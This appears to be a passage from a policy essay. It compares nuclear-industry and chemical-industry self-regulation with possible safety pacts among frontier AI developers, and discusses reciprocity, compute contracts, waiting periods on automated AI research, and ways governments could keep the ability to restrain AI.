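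But INPO has always been backed by a regulator, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can shut a plant. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees shows why this mattered. INPO had criticised the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then wrote to the owner's directors about the company's failings, and its two most senior executives soon left.

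In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of the electricity it would have produced at full power all year. By 2007 the figure was above 91%, and most plants had no automatic emergency shutdowns in a year, compared with six before. INPO is not a neutral judge of its own success, and the NRC's rules must have contributed. INPO still works alongside the regulator and wrote a section of the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, published in May 2026.

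Keeping the promise was also good business, because going from 63% to 91% gave an owner about 44% more electricity from the same reactor. A company that taught another how to do this seldom lost customers, because most utilities had a local monopoly and state commissions set their prices. Some states later let power companies compete, but INPO reports that its members kept sharing safety information, though not their costs or marketing data. Such an arrangement can therefore survive some competition once it exists.

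### Chemical companies that promised to pollute less

In 1984, gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. A few years later, the main American association of chemical manufacturers adopted Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, accidents and safe handling that every member had to promise to follow. In the programme's first decade, the association required no outside inspections and had no record of expelling companies that ignored their promise.

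King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, worked. They took the toxic releases that factories reported to the US government between 1987 and 1996, weighted them by toxicity, and compared each factory with the norm for its size and line of business. Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members.

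This is poor evidence that promises work without inspection, though it doesn't prove that the programme made any company pollute more. Companies with a bad record may have joined to improve their reputation, and the codes may have pushed non-members to improve as well. Later work by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that members' plants polluted about 16% more than comparable plants but had fewer accidents. One plausible reason is that an accident injures a company's own workers and stops its production, while its neighbours bear most of the harm from pollution.

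Dasdan cites the economist Elinor Ostrom, who found that communities could manage a shared resource if the group was small, its boundaries were clear, members could monitor one another, and penalties started light and increased. INPO had all of these features. Responsible Care had no real monitoring and no penalties. Its members also competed for customers, so a company that spent money on cleaner production could lose sales to one that only claimed to have done so.

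### How the AI industry compares

The table below shows whether nuclear power and AI meet the conditions for reciprocity, and whether the factors that restrained would-be rulers and leading states are present in each. These are rough judgements.

| Condition | US nuclear companies | Frontier AI developers | Could policy change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same parties deal with one another for a long time | Yes | Probably | Very little |
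| They are of similar strength | It hardly mattered, as they seldom competed | In models, yes; in money and chips, less so | Partly |
| They see breaches in time | Yes, through visits | Releases, yes; training, mostly not | Yes |
| Punishment costs the punisher little | Yes | Not reliably | Yes |
| No single breach is decisive | Yes | So far, but automated research could change this | Partly, by slowing it |
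| Membership is closed | Yes, since every plant needs a licence | No | At home, yes; abroad, only with other states |
| The parties are free to keep their word | Yes | Mostly, at a price | Yes |
| Those at risk of domination have something to withhold | No company threatened to dominate anyone | For now | Partly |

#### How long they will deal with one another

AI developers plan to operate for a long time. By November 2026 Anthropic had committed to spending $900.9 billion, mostly on computing, with about half due after 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Developers also release new models every few months, so they can respond to one another several times a year.

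Suppose a developer values money a year from now at 80% of money today and sees a 30% chance each year that someone wins outright and ends the contest. Its discount factor is then 0.56 per year, or about 0.87 per three-month round, which is well above the 0.5 needed in the earlier two-developer example. Impatience alone is therefore unlikely to break a pact, unless executives become sure that a particular model is the last that matters.

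#### How often the lead changes hands

On LMArena, a public ranking in which users vote between anonymous answers, OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed on top for most of a year until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in March 2024. Over the next twenty months OpenAI, Google and xAI all held first place, usually for weeks or a few months at a time. In November 2024 first place changed hands three times in about a week. The ranking measures what users like, not usefulness for research, but it shows that no launch settled which company would stay ahead.

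Competition between AI developers was still close in late 2026. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, and that Google says the last one ranks first on an index of coding agents. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that Anthropic had gone through a difficult period in the third quarter.

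Frequent changes in who leads encourage reciprocity, because a developer that leads today and expects to trail next year has a selfish reason to accept rules that would then protect it. But developers with similar models may have very different resources, and a company can think it is about to take a lasting lead even if no company has done so before.

The leader's motives will also always look suspicious. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei called for restraint while his company was winning and preparing to sell shares.

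#### What rivals can see

A model's release is public knowledge within hours, and anyone with access can test the model, so a promise about releases is fairly easy to check. Training is much harder to see. If Anthropic had started pretraining its next model in November as first planned, its rivals would have had no simple way to find out.

Stock-market listings help a little, because a listed company has to publish accounts. Anthropic's accounts show that it spent less than a third of its $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 on serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Most of the rest went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Rivals could notice a large change in these proportions, but only months later, and the accounts do not separate training from other research. OpenAI has filed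 its listing papers confidentially and will not list this year.

Faster development makes the problem worse because it leaves less time for inspection. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each developer to publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check one. If checking takes three months, inspectors can report before the next model exists when building takes six months, but not when it takes two.

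#### What punishment costs

Cutting off a cheating developer's computing power would hurt bystanders less than racing to punish it. AI developers are unusually well placed to do this because some rent computing power from others. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion under contracts that run into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month by December, compared with $1.25 billion in the two companies' first deal.

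From March, 90 days' notice is enough to end the SpaceXAI arrangement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). SpaceXAI would lose about $37 billion a year by ending it, but chips are so scarce that it could probably find another tenant, so ending the arrangement as a punishment might cost it little. But this would also hurt a competitor, and outsiders could not easily tell whether SpaceXAI was enforcing a promise or seeking an advantage. The nuclear companies avoid much of this problem because an insurer that does not compete with them to sell electricity decides whether to refuse cover.

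#### Whether one breach could decide the contest

So far no single model has put its developer permanently ahead. Automated research is the main reason to expect that this might change. In the earlier example, it cut capability's doubling time from a year to two months. The leading American developers are usually about three months apart, and a rival that far behind would fall from 84% of the leader's capability to 35%. A balance that lasted for years could disappear within one cycle of model development.

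People disagree about how close AI developers are to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. Google's Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company saw early signs of it. According to Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's share prospectus, achieving it is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Amodei thinks today's models cannot build a successor without people but may be able to soon, and he calls letting them do so dangerous and ill-advised for any company.

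There is also good reason to expect a slower change, because research needs experiments that run on chips, and Anthropic says it already has fewer than it could use. A million automated researchers might spend much of their time waiting for the same computers, and a rival with more chips could catch up.

Anthropic has adopted a rule that would slow the loop. A newly trained model that advances the frontier may not work on future models for 14 days, except for safety research. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describes the rule as experimental. Amodei wants a law to require 60 to 90 days. If every doubling takes one new model, and each wait adds its full length to a two-month cycle, the rival three months behind would do as follows:

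| Waiting period for everyone | Time for capability to double | Rival's share of the leader's capability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61 days | 35% |
| 14 days | 75 days | 43% |
| 60 days | 121 days | 59% |
| 90 days | 151 days | 66% |

These figures overstate the rule's effect, because older models and human researchers would keep working during the wait. Still, a 90-day wait could preserve much of the balance, while a 14-day wait would change little.

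#### Developers outside the agreement

Running a nuclear plant in the United States requires a licence, but no similar requirement limits who can develop AI. Chinese developers would be the most important outsiders to an agreement among American ones. Amodei thinks that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that the gap had averaged seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. In late 2025, it estimated that open models from any country were an average of about three months behind the best closed ones.

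If the American developers halved their pace and the Chinese developers did not, the gap would shrink by half a month each month. A six-month lead would last a year, and a twelve-month lead would last two. That is about as long as the extra time Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk, so a pact without China could still be worth having, but it would not last long. If all the American developers delayed by six weeks, they would lose between an eighth and a quarter of their lead.

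This calculation may be too pessimistic, since some followers advance by copying published methods or training on a leader's output, and they have less to copy if the leader slows. Dasdan lists low barriers to entry as one reason AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons. That seems wrong for a developer that wants to build the most capable model, as Anthropic's commitments of $900 billion suggest, but staying a few months behind costs much less.

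The usual threats also have less force against Chinese developers, who have less to lose by refusing to cooperate because American export controls already restrict their access to the best chips. The United States could offer to relax the controls if they cooperated. Amodei opposes relaxing them but also wants to pursue coordination with China. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is useful but falls far short of a shared limit.

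#### Contracts and investors

Amodei acknowledges that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. Computing contracts are the clearest example, because a developer must keep paying while it holds back. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft for reserved capacity even if that capacity goes unused. Reuters estimated that about 80% of an earlier total of $518 billion in commitments could not be canceled or was payable regardless of use, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. The newer totals are less firm. Infobae reports that about $214 billion of the $895 billion disclosed in early November is subject to termination rights or conditions such as financing.

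EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026, or about $8 billion for every six weeks, the length of Anthropic's delay. But Anthropic could use some of its training chips to serve customers during a pause, since it has more demand than it can serve and bought $5 billion of expensive short-term computing to meet it. In the short run, a pause in training might even improve its profits.

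The pressure grows if the pause lasts. Anthropic's customers can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*), and many would leave for a better model. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost about $103 billion a year on average, more than twice what Anthropic was earning in the second quarter. Revenue has grown since then, but the company will need it to keep growing.

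Anthropic's investors have limited legal power to prevent a delay because the company is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The directors could defend a delay on that basis. The people the company affects gain much less from this arrangement, since only shareholders can sue if the directors get the balance wrong.

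Investors did not obviously punish restraint either. Anthropic's shares had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before Amodei announced the waiting period and the delay. They then rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026), in *AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, since investors may have welcomed something else or thought the delay too short to matter. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect investors to punish restraint over time, because they have paid for data centres on the assumption that progress will be fast.

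Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus in October that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. Five weeks later, Anthropic announced a delay of its own and paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. The company evidently had more freedom than he thought. It is less clear whether it could delay for a year, and the Pentagon or a court might object even if investors did not. Competition lawyers already advise AI companies on making safety pacts less risky (e.g. Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026, *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*).

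#### What everyone else can withhold

Peer pressure among developers does not by itself protect people outside the industry. Foragers, merchants and weaker states restrained the strong by refusing them something, and several groups can still restrain AI developers in the same way.

Skilled workers can refuse to join an AI developer. Amodei asks people who choose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and says that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but worries that some candidates cite whatever reason Anthropic wants to hear. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he also objects that Anthropic races to stay ahead so that other companies will copy its standards, which makes those companies race too. Pressure from recruits works for practices that attract staff, and would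 weaken as AI replaced the staff.

Customers could punish a developer by leaving together. If a boycott cost Anthropic a quarter of its $81 billion run rate, or about $20 billion a year, the company could cover that loss for over six years with its $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, assuming nothing else changed. If the customers went to OpenAI, the boycott would also strengthen another developer.

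Local communities may have more leverage, because data centres need land and electricity. Anthropic warned investors that opposition to data centres has "become more organized and coordinated across jurisdictions", according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. A town can block a data centre without proving that its owner has broken a promise. But other towns may want the jobs and taxes, so one town's refusal has little effect unless they refuse too, much as a merchant's boycott of a port had little effect unless other merchants joined it.

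### Which conditions policy could change

Governments could help most with detection and punishment. Anthropic told investors that the damage from a catastrophic AI incident might be too large to insure. If so, insurers can't restrain a reckless developer by refusing to cover it. A law could instead require developers to insure one another, for which the nuclear industry is a useful model.

Suppose five developers had to share the cost of any AI accident equally, up to $100 billion. If one of them cut corners and raised the yearly chance of such an accident by one percentage point, each of the other four would face an extra expected cost of $200 million a year, more than twice INPO's entire 2007 budget of $81.6 million. The developers would have good reason to pay for inspectors and to believe their reports. But the arrangement would make developers watch for accidents, and a company might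 gradually come to dominate everyone else without ever having one.

A government could also require computing contracts to let suppliers suspend service when an independent auditor finds a serious breach. Having the auditor decide whether there was a breach would answer the suspicion that suppliers were using safety to hurt a competitor. The auditor would also have to judge the suppliers that develop AI, but these companies own many of the chips they use, and the contracts would not cover those chips.

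Whether a breach could be decisive depends partly on the technology, which policy cannot choose, but a waiting period could at least allow more time. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that some safety experts consider Amodei's proposal too weak, and that Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video company Argil, fears the official who would have the power to halt development, and thinks the largest developers would write the rules. His objection is stronger against a regulator that could approve or refuse each model at will than against a fixed waiting period for everyone.

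Outsiders are the hardest problem for any one government. It can license developers on its own territory, and chip supply is concentrated enough for a few governments to restrict newcomers elsewhere. But a single government cannot make another state's developers keep a promise, nor can it take back methods that everyone already knows.

Barnett sorts the ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI by how hard they would be to undo:

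| How hard to undo | Examples |
|---|---|
| Reversible | AI companies' political influence; states' refusal to allow inspections; weak enforcement |
| Difficult | Losing track of chips; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI |
| Almost impossible | Better training methods; the creation or release of catastrophically dangerous models |

On this view, a government unsure whether it will ever want to restrain AI should first protect the options it could not recover later. It could register chips before they spread and put a waiting period in place before automated research speeds up, even if it left the pacing rules until afterwards. Barnett rates dependence on AI as difficult to undo. Dependence also weakens the last condition in the comparison with nuclear power, because people who cannot work or run their hospitals without a company's models will find it hard to threaten to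 stop using them.
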